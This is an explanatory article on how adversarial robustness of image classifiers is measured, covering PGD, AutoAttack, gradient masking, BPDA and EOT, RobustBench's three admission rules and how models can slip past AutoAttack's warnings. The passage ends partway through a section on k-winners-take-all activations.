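# The three restrictions on models in adversarial robustness benchmarks, and where the evaluations go wrong

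## How robust accuracy is measured, and why the measurement relies on gradients

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody deliberately makes a small change to its input. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers have written thousands of papers on robustness. Many propose a defence, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly show most of these papers to be wrong.

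*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard of the same name, meant to separate defences that work from those that only appear to. The leaderboard ranks image classifiers by how often they stay correct under attack. Because of how this score is computed, it accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, give the same output on every run and run no optimisation loop while classifying.

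### Robust accuracy, and why nobody computes it exactly

An image classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the model's answer is the class with the highest one. Let $y$ be the correct class. An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to the input such that

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

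The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small enough that the correct label should stay the same. RobustBench measures the size of the change with either the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, so a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8. The attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights (a "white-box" setting).

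Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation $\delta$. There are far too many perturbations to try one at a time, and the alternative is a proof that covers them all.

Such proofs exist for small networks. Most networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we fix whether each ReLU passes or blocks its input, the network becomes linear and easy to check. But a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ such combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. Their method skips many of the combinations, and they used it to verify properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

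Even approximating the answer is hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can approximate the smallest adversarial perturbation to within a factor of about $\ln n$ for a network of $n$ neurons, with size measured by the sum of the absolute changes. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), checking that a property holds for every allowed input is coNP-complete (the counterpart of NP-complete) even for ReLU networks only four units wide. These are worst-case results, and the tools have improved a good deal since 2017, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still puts the practical limit at a few million neurons. Verification tools therefore either run a complete check, which takes more computation, or approximate the bounds, as *Improving Certified Robustness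 via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes.

An approximate proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy because it certifies some inputs as safe and leaves the rest undecided. An attack gives an upper bound. When an attack succeeds, anyone can confirm the error by running the model on the altered image, so the original image certainly doesn't count as robust. When an attack fails, the perturbation may not exist, or the attack may have missed it. RobustBench reports only upper bounds, on the grounds that they are usually much closer to the true robust accuracy. The two bounds nearly meet for one model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a verified lower bound of 93.32% for this model and an upper bound of 93.96% from attacks, which leaves 64 of the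 10,000 test images undecided. For most models no useful lower bound exists, so only the attack result is available.

The error in an upper bound runs in one direction only. Accuracy on an ordinary test set may come out a little high or a little low by luck, but robust accuracy under attack can only come out too high. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the error a name. They write $L(\theta)$ for the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ under the worst allowed perturbations, and $\hat L(\theta, a)$ for the average loss under the perturbations that a particular attack $a$ finds. The difference,

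$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, a) = L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, a),$$

is the model's obscurity to that attack. A high measured score can mean few adversarial perturbations or high obscurity, and the score alone can't tell the two apart. Worse, a designer who tries many variants of a defence and keeps the one with the best score is selecting for both. Uesato and colleagues re-tested several published defences with stronger attacks. A denoising defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, went from 75% to 0%.

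### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for an adversarial perturbation is to follow a gradient. The attacker picks a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of $L$ with respect to the input gives, for every pixel value at once, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. Training also uses the gradient of a loss, but it adjusts the weights and holds the images fixed.

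PGD, or projected gradient descent, is the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test. For the $\ell_\infty$ limit it works like this:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within $\epsilon$ of it.
2. Run the model forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient at the current point.
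3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, because under this limit each pixel has its own full allowance.
4. If a value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or has left the range from 0 to 1, clip it back. This is the projection.
5. Repeat, and check whether the model's answer has changed.

In symbols, $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the clipping. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image.

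A model small enough to check by hand shows the attack at work. Take an image of three pixels and the score

$$s(x) = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 0.3,$$

where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The image $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ is a cat, and its score is 0.2. The weights are $1, -1, 1$, so their absolute values sum to 3. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the most that any allowed change can take off the score is $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$. That is more than the margin of 0.2, so an adversarial perturbation exists. With a step size of 0.03, PGD lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second, and the score goes from 0.2 to 0.11, to 0.02, to −0.07. The third step has already turned the cat into a dog. A fourth step runs into the limit and stops at $(0.4, 0.6, 0.4)$, with a score of −0.1, the worst possible.

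Real networks aren't linear, so following the gradient uphill isn't guaranteed to reach the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues argued from experiment that it usually gets close. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that uses only gradients. This gives no assurance about a model whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

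### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Whoever runs PGD has to choose the step size and the loss, and a poor choice of either can make the test unreliable. Croce and Hein's 2020 paper introduced AutoAttack to remove those choices. AutoAttack consists of four attacks with the same settings for every model, and RobustBench runs it on every submission.

The first attack runs APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, so that it can explore before smaller steps refine the result. With the standard budget of 100 iterations, it checks its progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has not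 improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check.

Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers train on. It is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, computed from the logits $z$ by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Its gradient is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

and it shrinks to nothing as $p_y$ approaches 1. A model can bring this about without becoming any more robust. Multiply all its logits by 40 and every decision stays the same, but a lead of 5 over the next class becomes a lead of 200. The other class then has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The computed gradient is exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

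The second attack is APGD again, on a loss that doesn't have this weakness. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{b - a}{h_1 - h_3},$$

where $a$ is the logit of the correct class, $b$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the logits are 5, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is $-1/4$. Multiply them by 40 and it is $-40/160$, the same number. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss, which pushes the image towards one particular wrong class, and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

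The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest adversarial perturbation and then compares its size with the limit, whereas PGD looks for any adversarial perturbation inside the limit. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes how FAB treats the network as linear around the current point to estimate where the boundary between the correct class and another class lies. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the estimated distance to the boundary is the gap between the two logits divided by the sum of the absolute values of that gap's gradient. For the three-pixel cat this is $0.2/3 \approx 0.067$, which is below 0.1 and agrees with the result above. FAB moves to the estimated boundary, with a bias towards the original image. Once it has crossed, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and looks for a closer crossing. Multiplying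 the logits by a constant also leaves this estimate unchanged, because the constant cancels.

The last attack, Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, *Square Attack*, 2019), uses only the model's output scores and no gradients. It begins by adding vertical stripes of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to the image. Then it picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, and runs the model. If the correct class's score has fallen relative to the others, it keeps the change. Otherwise it discards it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. AutoAttack allows 5,000 tries per image.

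The attacks run in that order, each one only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The AutoAttack robust accuracy is the share of the test set left after the last attack. Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on full test sets, which shows how much each contributes. All figures are percentages of images still classified correctly.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
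|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

The first row shows why gradients are useful in practice. On a model whose gradients are informative, 100 gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss reduce accuracy to 44.75%, while 5,000 tries of random search reduce it only to 53.10%. Without gradients, the test would overstate this model's robustness by about nine points. The second row shows the logit-scaling problem in a published model. The cross-entropy attack barely lowers the model's accuracy, while the other three attacks cut it by a third or more. On the MNIST model, random search is the most effective attack. AutoAttack combines four attacks because no single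 one is reliable on every model. Across 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and the difference was more than ten points in 13.

### A rounding step that stops the attack

If we round each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before the three-pixel model computes its score, the image $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ doesn't change, and its score is still 0.2. But a small change to any pixel no longer affects the score, because any value between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5. The gradient is therefore exactly zero. PGD multiplies its step size by zero, so the image stays the same however many iterations we run, and based on PGD we would count the model as robust at this image.

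The rounding does not make the model robust on this input, because the perturbation that worked before still works. The point $(0.4, 0.6, 0.4)$ differs from the original by 0.1 in each pixel, which the limit allows. It lies on the grid, so the rounding does not change it, and its score is $0.4 - 0.6 + 0.4 - 0.3 = -0.1$.

A random starting point helps a little here. All three pixels have to round the right way, each with probability one quarter, so one start in 64 produces a wrong answer by luck. But if the same total weight were spread evenly over 3,000 pixels, about as many values as a CIFAR-10 image has, a random start would have to land more than fifty standard deviations from its average to change the answer. Square Attack would break the three-pixel model easily, since it jumps straight to changes of $\pm 0.1$ and there are only eight combinations. On a real image it has to search a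 far larger set, and the table's first row shows this handicap.

Suppose instead that the model rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.5. Every point within 0.1 of the original then rounds back to $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, so the score is always 0.2 and the model really is robust at this image. The gradient is again zero and PGD produces exactly the same output as before, so a zero gradient can occur whether or not the model is robust.

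This is gradient masking, where adversarial perturbations exist but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them. It can happen by accident. The MNIST model in the table was trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under an $\ell_2$ limit of 2.5. Its robust accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 random restarts and 2.4% under a single run of Square Attack.

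*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable, and distinguishes three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the model has no usable derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. Rounding is the simplest example. Stochastic gradients come from models that make random choices while classifying, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, typically a loop that feeds its output back in as input. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by one factor per round, so if each of fifty rounds halves it, less than a millionth of a billionth is left.

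Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. They also list checks for obfuscated gradients. An attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat one that does, and a working attack should always succeed when the perturbation has no limit. The rounded model fails the second check. When $\epsilon$ is raised to 1, any image may turn into any other, but PGD started from the cat still doesn't change the image.

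### Getting round masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to deal with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real model in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces the component that shatters the gradient with a smooth function close to it. Rounding changes its input only slightly, so the natural replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. On the rounded cat, the backward pass again gives the weights $1, -1, 1$. The first step of 0.03 reaches $(0.47, 0.53, 0.47)$, which rounds back to the start, so the score doesn't change. The approximate gradient still points the same way, so the attack continues. The second step reaches $(0.44, 0.56, 0.44)$, which rounds to $(0.4, 0.6, 0.4)$ and gives a score of −0.1.

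Using the real forward pass prevents false reports of success. An attacker who replaced the rounding with the identity in both the forward and backward passes would be attacking the model without its rounding. They would report success against the version that rounds to multiples of 0.5, even though no adversarial perturbation exists for that version at this image.

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. When its designers attacked a network with this encoding but no other defence, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50%. BPDA reduced that to 0% under the same limit. The designers also trained a second network against their own attack and measured 80% accuracy, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for Mądry's adversarially trained model without any encoding, so training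 against a weak attack had produced a weaker model as well as an inflated score.

For stochastic gradients the attacker averages. EOT, expectation over transformation, targets $\bar f$, the model's average output over its random choices, and estimates the gradient from $n$ separate runs:

$$\nabla \bar f(x) \approx \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n},$$

where $g_1$ is the gradient at $x$ on the first run, $g_2$ the gradient on the second, and so on. Any gradient attack can then use the result. For randomised models Croce and Hein had APGD average 20 gradients at every step. The price is that the attack takes 20 times as long, and some noise remains in the estimate.

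Averaging gradients over many runs doesn't help if the gradient is zero on every run. If the three-pixel model adds a small amount of random noise before it rounds, its average score responds smoothly to the input, but the gradient of each run is still zero, and so is the mean over a thousand runs. An attacker then needs to apply BPDA on each run and average the resulting gradients with EOT. Athalye and colleagues used this combination on two defences that were both random and non-differentiable. For long loops, they either used BPDA to skip the loop on the backward pass or rewrote the problem in new variables that the loop leaves unchanged.

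A transfer attack doesn't use the defended model's gradients. The attacker builds the perturbation on another model, often the same network without its defence, and tries it on the target. For example, the point $(0.4, 0.6, 0.4)$, found on the unrounded model, transfers to the version that rounds to multiples of 0.1. A successful transfer attack is as conclusive as any other successful attack, but a failed one is very weak evidence of robustness, because the two models may just be vulnerable to different perturbations. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

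Choosing among these tools takes knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it and respecting only the limits on the perturbation. By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included some such attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen of these defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one without new techniques. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering what the new one required. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper's main conclusion is that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

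A leaderboard needs one test that runs the same way on every model, so RobustBench accepts only the kinds of models on which AutoAttack has been reliable. Beside each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, it also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached on that model.

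## The three admission rules and the reasons given for them

RobustBench ranks a model only if it meets three conditions. In the words of Croce and colleagues, the classifier must

1. "have in general non-zero gradients with respect to the inputs",
2. "have a fully deterministic forward pass", and
3. not have "an optimization loop in the forward pass".

The forward pass is the whole computation from image to logits. Croce and colleagues chose these conditions after Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences. They noticed that the same few features made standard attacks fail on many of those models, and they wanted to exclude defences that make an attack fail without making the model more robust.

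Without usable gradients, an attacker has to use methods like Square Attack, which work less well. BPDA can often supply a substitute gradient, but someone has to choose the replacement function for each defence, and Croce and colleagues doubt that this can become a fixed procedure. They also knew of no defence with competitive robustness that relied solely on zero gradients over large parts of the input space, so the rule seemed unlikely to exclude strong defences. The words "in general" allow ordinary ReLU networks, whose gradient can also be zero at some inputs. Croce and colleagues don't specify how many such inputs are too many.

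Croce and colleagues give two reasons for the rule against randomness. First, random outputs add variance to every estimate an attack relies on, whether or not the attack uses gradients. When the noise is larger than the effect of changing one square of the image, for instance, Square Attack will often keep bad changes and discard good ones. EOT often helps, but Tramèr and colleagues had shown that it isn't always enough. Second, a random model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its robust accuracy measures something different from a deterministic model's. They accept that randomness can improve robustness and that some proofs of robustness depend on it.

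An optimisation loop makes backpropagation, in their words, "very difficult or extremely expensive". For an image that survives every attack, AutoAttack already computes about 1,900 gradients (100 for APGD on cross-entropy, and 900 each for targeted APGD and targeted FAB) and then runs the model another 5,000 times for Square Attack. Suppose a defence performs 20 rounds of optimisation on each image, and each round takes about as much computation as one gradient of the plain network. Each of those gradients and model runs then takes at least 20 times as much computation. If the defence is also random and the attacker averages 20 gradients, the gradient attacks take 400 times as much. The backward pass must also keep the intermediate results of all 20 rounds in memory. Evaluators usually end up designing a separate attack for each such defence, combining hand-crafted losses.

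### A trivial defence from 2018

Croce and colleagues mention that an earlier project had discussed some of these restrictions. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders submit models that tell birds from bicycles and attackers submit any image that human judges find unambiguous. The contest was to start with a warm-up using three fixed attacks: two that search for small pixel changes without using the model's gradients, and one that tries rotations and shifts. Brown and colleagues expected many "uninteresting defenses" that would beat only these attacks, and they wrote one themselves in an appendix.

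In three lines of code, the model adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel, runs an ordinary network, and replaces the network's outputs with 1 for the highest class and 0 for the other. SPSA, one of the warm-up attacks, estimates a gradient from the differences between outputs at nearby points, and setting the outputs to exactly 1 and 0 removes those differences. The other pixel attack uses only the model's final answer and follows the boundary between the two classes. The noise shifts this boundary slightly on every run, so the attack can't follow it. The attack that rotates and shifts images still works because it tries its options by brute force.

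This gives little protection in the three-pixel cat example from the previous section. The noise added to the score has a standard deviation of about 0.087. The original image scores 0.2, so the defended model answers "cat" about 99% of the time. The image at $(0.4, 0.6, 0.4)$ scores −0.1, and the model answers "dog" about 88% of the time, so the old adversarial perturbation works almost as well as before.

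An attacker who knows about the noise can use it to recover the gradient. After one PGD step of 0.03, the model answers "dog" on about 10% of runs, up from 1%, so the attacker can find the right direction by running the model a few hundred times at each point and counting the answers. But neither of the two fixed attacks does this.

Brown and colleagues took the defence as a reason to replace fixed attacks with human attackers, who can read each defence's code and design an attack for it. They did not list banned models, and RobustBench's three rules do not appear in their paper. Their proposed contest would have accepted any defence in readable code that could process one image per minute on a P100 graphics processor, and the first to stay unbroken for 90 days would have won half the prize money. According to the project's repository, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, this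 phase would begin only once someone had conclusively solved the warm-up.

Another contest from the same year came closer to RobustBench's rules. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018) required each classifier to give deterministic decisions, keep no state, handle one image at a time and finish within 40 milliseconds on a K80 graphics processor. The time limit didn't mention optimisation, but it would have excluded most long loops. The organisers ran automatic attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. The contest with human attackers allowed models one minute per image, 1,500 times as long. It makes sense that the contest with automatic attacks restricted models much more. RobustBench also runs a fixed attack on every model, so it always faces the problem of the warm-up.

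### The warnings built into AutoAttack

The *AutoAttack* repository (Croce and Hein, 2020) has included automatic checks since September 2021. They print a warning but don't stop the evaluation, so a user who overlooks the warning still gets a score.

The check for randomness runs the model five times on the first batch of images (250 by default) and compares the outputs. The code changes in *AutoAttackFix*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, show that the tolerance is 0.0001. If the outputs vary by more, AutoAttack recommends switching to its version for random models. That version runs APGD on the cross-entropy and DLR losses, averaging 20 gradients at each step. It leaves out Square Attack, so it has no gradient-free attack. If a model both adds noise and rounds its input, all 20 gradients are zero, so the recommended test is weaker than the standard one.

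AutoAttack's way of counting also understates the accuracy of random models. After each attack, it runs the model once on the altered image and drops the image if the answer is wrong. Suppose a random model classifies each image correctly 90% of the time, and no attack changes this. AutoAttack tests each image once before the attacks and once after each of the four, so an image survives with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and the reported score would be 59% instead of 90%.

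A developer using the name Buntender makes this complaint in *Fixed evaluation of models with random defenses*, a proposed change to AutoAttack's code, and adds that dropping an image early also prevents later, perhaps better attacks from running on it. Liu and colleagues published the corrected version, which runs the model 20 times on each altered image and keeps the image with the lowest accuracy. This increased the attack's success rate by up to 10 percentage points on models that clean their inputs with a diffusion model. So the measured score of a random model, unlike that of a deterministic one, can be wrong in either direction.

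AutoAttack also warns if the outputs look like probabilities, meaning they lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, with a tolerance of 0.00001. The usual cause is a softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, left at the end of the network. The softmax removes the DLR loss's protection against large logits. If the correct class's logit leads by 200, its softmax output is 1 and all the others are stored as 0. The DLR loss is then $(0-1)/(1-0) = -1$, and its gradient is zero. The loss would have worked normally on the logits themselves.

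Brown and colleagues' trivial defence would trigger this warning, since its outputs are also 0s and 1s that sum to 1. But multiplying the outputs by 2 would remove the warning, because they would no longer sum to 1. The defence would still be just as hard to attack.

A third check looks for images whose gradient is exactly zero at the point where APGD starts. It runs only for the DLR loss, because with cross-entropy a zero gradient may just mean that the logits are large, which a different loss can solve. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, demonstrates this problem using a model whose robust accuracy under PGD is 1.00 because the attack never changes the image. The tutorial then switches to a different loss.

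The check can't tell whether a non-zero gradient is any use. Take the cat model that rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1, and subtract a tiny smooth term from its score:

$$s'(x) = s(\mathrm{round}(x)) - 0.001\,(x_1 - x_2 + x_3).$$

The gradient is now $(-0.001, 0.001, -0.001)$ almost everywhere. PGD uses only the signs, so it takes full-size steps in exactly the wrong direction. It ends at $(0.6, 0.4, 0.6)$, where the model's confidence in "cat" is higher than before, although the model still classifies $(0.4, 0.6, 0.4)$ as "dog". The model has non-zero gradients, is deterministic and contains no loop, so it satisfies all three rules as written.

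To detect optimisation loops, AutoAttack traces the function calls during one forward pass and warns if the model calls the gradient functions of PyTorch, the software library in which most of these models are written. An ordinary classifier does not need gradients to classify, so such a call is a good sign that the model is optimising something. But a loop can optimise without calling these functions. It might try random changes and keep the best, estimate slopes from differences between outputs, or use a gradient formula that the programmer worked out by hand. A model that computes a single gradient and never repeats the step will also trigger the warning, although it has no loop.

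The last warning appears after the attacks have finished, if Square Attack has lowered the score more than 0.2 percentage points below the result of the gradient attacks, which is more than 20 images in a test set of 10,000. Croce and colleagues added it because of one model by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, the figure fell to 7.40%.

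This is probably the most useful warning, because it depends on the attacks' results, not on how the model is written. But it only works if Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail. When a model outputs only 1s and 0s, Square Attack has nothing to guide its search, because the score doesn't change until the predicted class does. Square Attack also isn't included in the version for random models, so a user who follows the randomness warning's advice and switches to that version won't see this warning.

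A model can get onto the leaderboard despite these warnings, but it must meet the three conditions and have a public paper, and its submitters must share the trained weights with the maintainers, who then run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may list a model temporarily without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified.

### Models close to the line

Some models follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. For example, a defence can add noise to the image using a random seed computed from a hash of the pixel values. A hash function turns any input into a number that changes completely when the input changes slightly. The same image always gets the same noise, so the forward pass is deterministic and five runs agree exactly. But a slightly different image gets entirely new noise, so the model behaves like a random one when an attacker takes small steps. EOT in its usual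 form doesn't help, because 20 runs at the same point all give the same gradient. The attacker has to replace the hash with fresh random seeds, average the gradients over those seeds, and test the resulting image on the real model.

Hashing also makes this defence less robust than it looks. With the limit $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the plain model is robust on the three-pixel cat, because no allowed change can lower its score of 0.2 by more than 0.03. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, each draw has about a 1% chance of producing "dog". If the attacker tries 500 images that differ from the original only in the last decimal places, each gets its own noise, and the chance that at least one is misclassified is over 99%. Since the model is deterministic, it will misclassify that image every time. Fixing one seed for all images would be much less harmful, because the noise would be a constant that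 gradient attacks can handle like any other part of the network.

A designer can also break the rule against randomness by accident. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, and designers are supposed to disable it before testing. If they forget, the outputs vary and AutoAttack prints its warning. They then have to disable dropout and restart the test.

The same mistake is harder to notice with batch normalisation, which in training mode rescales each image's values using averages over the whole batch. Five runs on the same batch give the same results, so no warning appears, but an image's classification can depend on the other images in its batch. AutoAttack regroups the surviving images after each attack, which may change their classifications. AIcrowd explicitly excluded such models by requiring entries to handle one image at a time. RobustBench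 excludes them only by implication, because it defines a classifier as a function of a single image.

Read literally, the paper's phrase "fully deterministic" would also exclude a large share of ordinary models, so the code's tolerance of 0.0001 is a more sensible rule here. Graphics processors may add long lists of numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding makes the result depend slightly on the order. In single precision, one rounding introduces an error of roughly one millionth in a logit of about 10. Even after many such errors accumulate, the variation normally stays below the tolerance, and it changes the predicted class only if two classes are almost tied. In half precision, which has only about three reliable digits, the same effect could trigger a false warning.

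The ban on loops is the hardest of the three rules to apply as worded. Suppose a model starts with each pixel value $z$ and takes three gradient steps of size 0.1 to reduce $z^2/2$ before it classifies. The gradient of $z^2/2$ is $z$, so each step multiplies the value by 0.9 and the whole loop multiplies it by 0.729. This is an optimisation loop in the forward pass, but any attack can differentiate the multiplication with very little computation, so neither of Croce and colleagues' objections to loops applies. AutoAttack gives a warning if the code uses PyTorch to compute the gradient, but not if the programmer writes "multiply by 0.9" three times, although the two models are identical as functions.

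Loops that don't optimise anything are allowed. RobustBench's documentation, by Croce and colleagues, lists a 2021 entry with a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation numerically, usually in many small steps. These steps make backpropagation difficult in some of the same ways as an optimisation loop.

### Reliable scores or an open leaderboard

Croce and colleagues considered a reliable evaluation more important than accepting every kind of defence. They admit that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and they promise to lift them if reliable standard tests for the excluded models appear. They name a standard evaluation for models that adapt at test time as one possible direction for future work.

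The problems with earlier leaderboards that had no such rules partly support the decision to adopt them. RobustML collected claims about defences and attacks by outside researchers, but ran no attacks of its own. It could accept any model, but outside researchers contributed too rarely to keep it current. Another leaderboard used RayS, an attack that needs only the model's final answer and so isn't affected by zero gradients. According to Croce and colleagues, it still tends to overestimate robustness, sometimes giving higher figures than the defences' original papers.

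The objection to the rules is that they exclude models by their form, when the evidence against those forms is only statistical. Croce and colleagues write that defences which break the rules "often" fail to improve robustness much, and their documentation makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees. A static model also gives the attacker an advantage, because its parameters are fixed and the attacker can search against them for as long as the budget allows. Random or adaptive models are meant to remove that advantage, but a designer whose model does so can't get it ranked. Since researchers like to publish results that rank well, they may stop working on such ideas. Croce and colleagues reported that the best entries were all variants of adversarial training, in which the designer trains the model on images that PGD has altered. This could be because adversarial training works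 best, or partly because the rules exclude some of its rivals.

I̶t is hard to measure how much this matters, because no list exists of good defences that nobody built.

Models that follow the rules have still improved. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit was 66.56% when Croce and colleagues described the leaderboard, and their documentation listed a model at 73.71% in May 2026.

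The same documentation gave the three conditions unchanged. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack code has barely changed either. As of September 2025, its last change was on 16 May 2024. One of the researchers behind the correction for random models asked for a review in March 2024, and Buntender's proposal was still open two years later.

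## Two activation functions that block gradients: k-winners-take-all and MeanSparse

A network applies an activation function, usually ReLU, to the values each layer produces. Two designs on the RobustBench leaderboard, k-winners-take-all and MeanSparse, change this step in a way that makes the gradient less useful to attacks. Both designs meet the three conditions because they are deterministic, contain no loop and have non-zero gradients at ordinary images. AutoAttack still overestimated their robustness, by about eleven percentage points for k-winners-take-all and two to three for MeanSparse, but the MeanSparse error affected the ranking more.

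### Keeping only the largest values in a layer

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced every ReLU in a network with k-winners-take-all, or k-WTA. This function keeps the $k$ largest values of a whole layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

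With $k=2$, the vector $(0.3,\ 1.7,\ -0.4,\ 0.9,\ 1.2)$ becomes $(0,\ 1.7,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1.2)$. Xiao and colleagues set $k$ to a fixed share $\gamma$ of each layer's size and got their best results with $\gamma$ at about 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a layer of 65,536 values keeps 6,553.

When ReLU switches a value off, that value has already shrunk to zero, so the next layer's input doesn't jump. With k-winners-take-all, a value can still be large when it drops out of the top $k$. It is immediately set to zero and another value takes its place, so the next layer's input changes suddenly.

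A model with one pixel $x$ and two neurons is enough to show what this does to an attack. Let

$$h_1 = x + 0.5, \qquad h_2 = 2x - 0.01,$$

keep only the larger of the two, and let the score be the first output minus the second, with a positive score meaning "cat". At $x = 0.5$ the neurons give $(1.00,\ 0.99)$. The function turns this into $(1.00,\ 0)$, and the score is 1.00. At $x = 0.52$ they give $(1.02,\ 1.03)$, which becomes $(0,\ 1.03)$, and the score is −1.03. A change of 0.02 has turned a confident cat into a confident dog.

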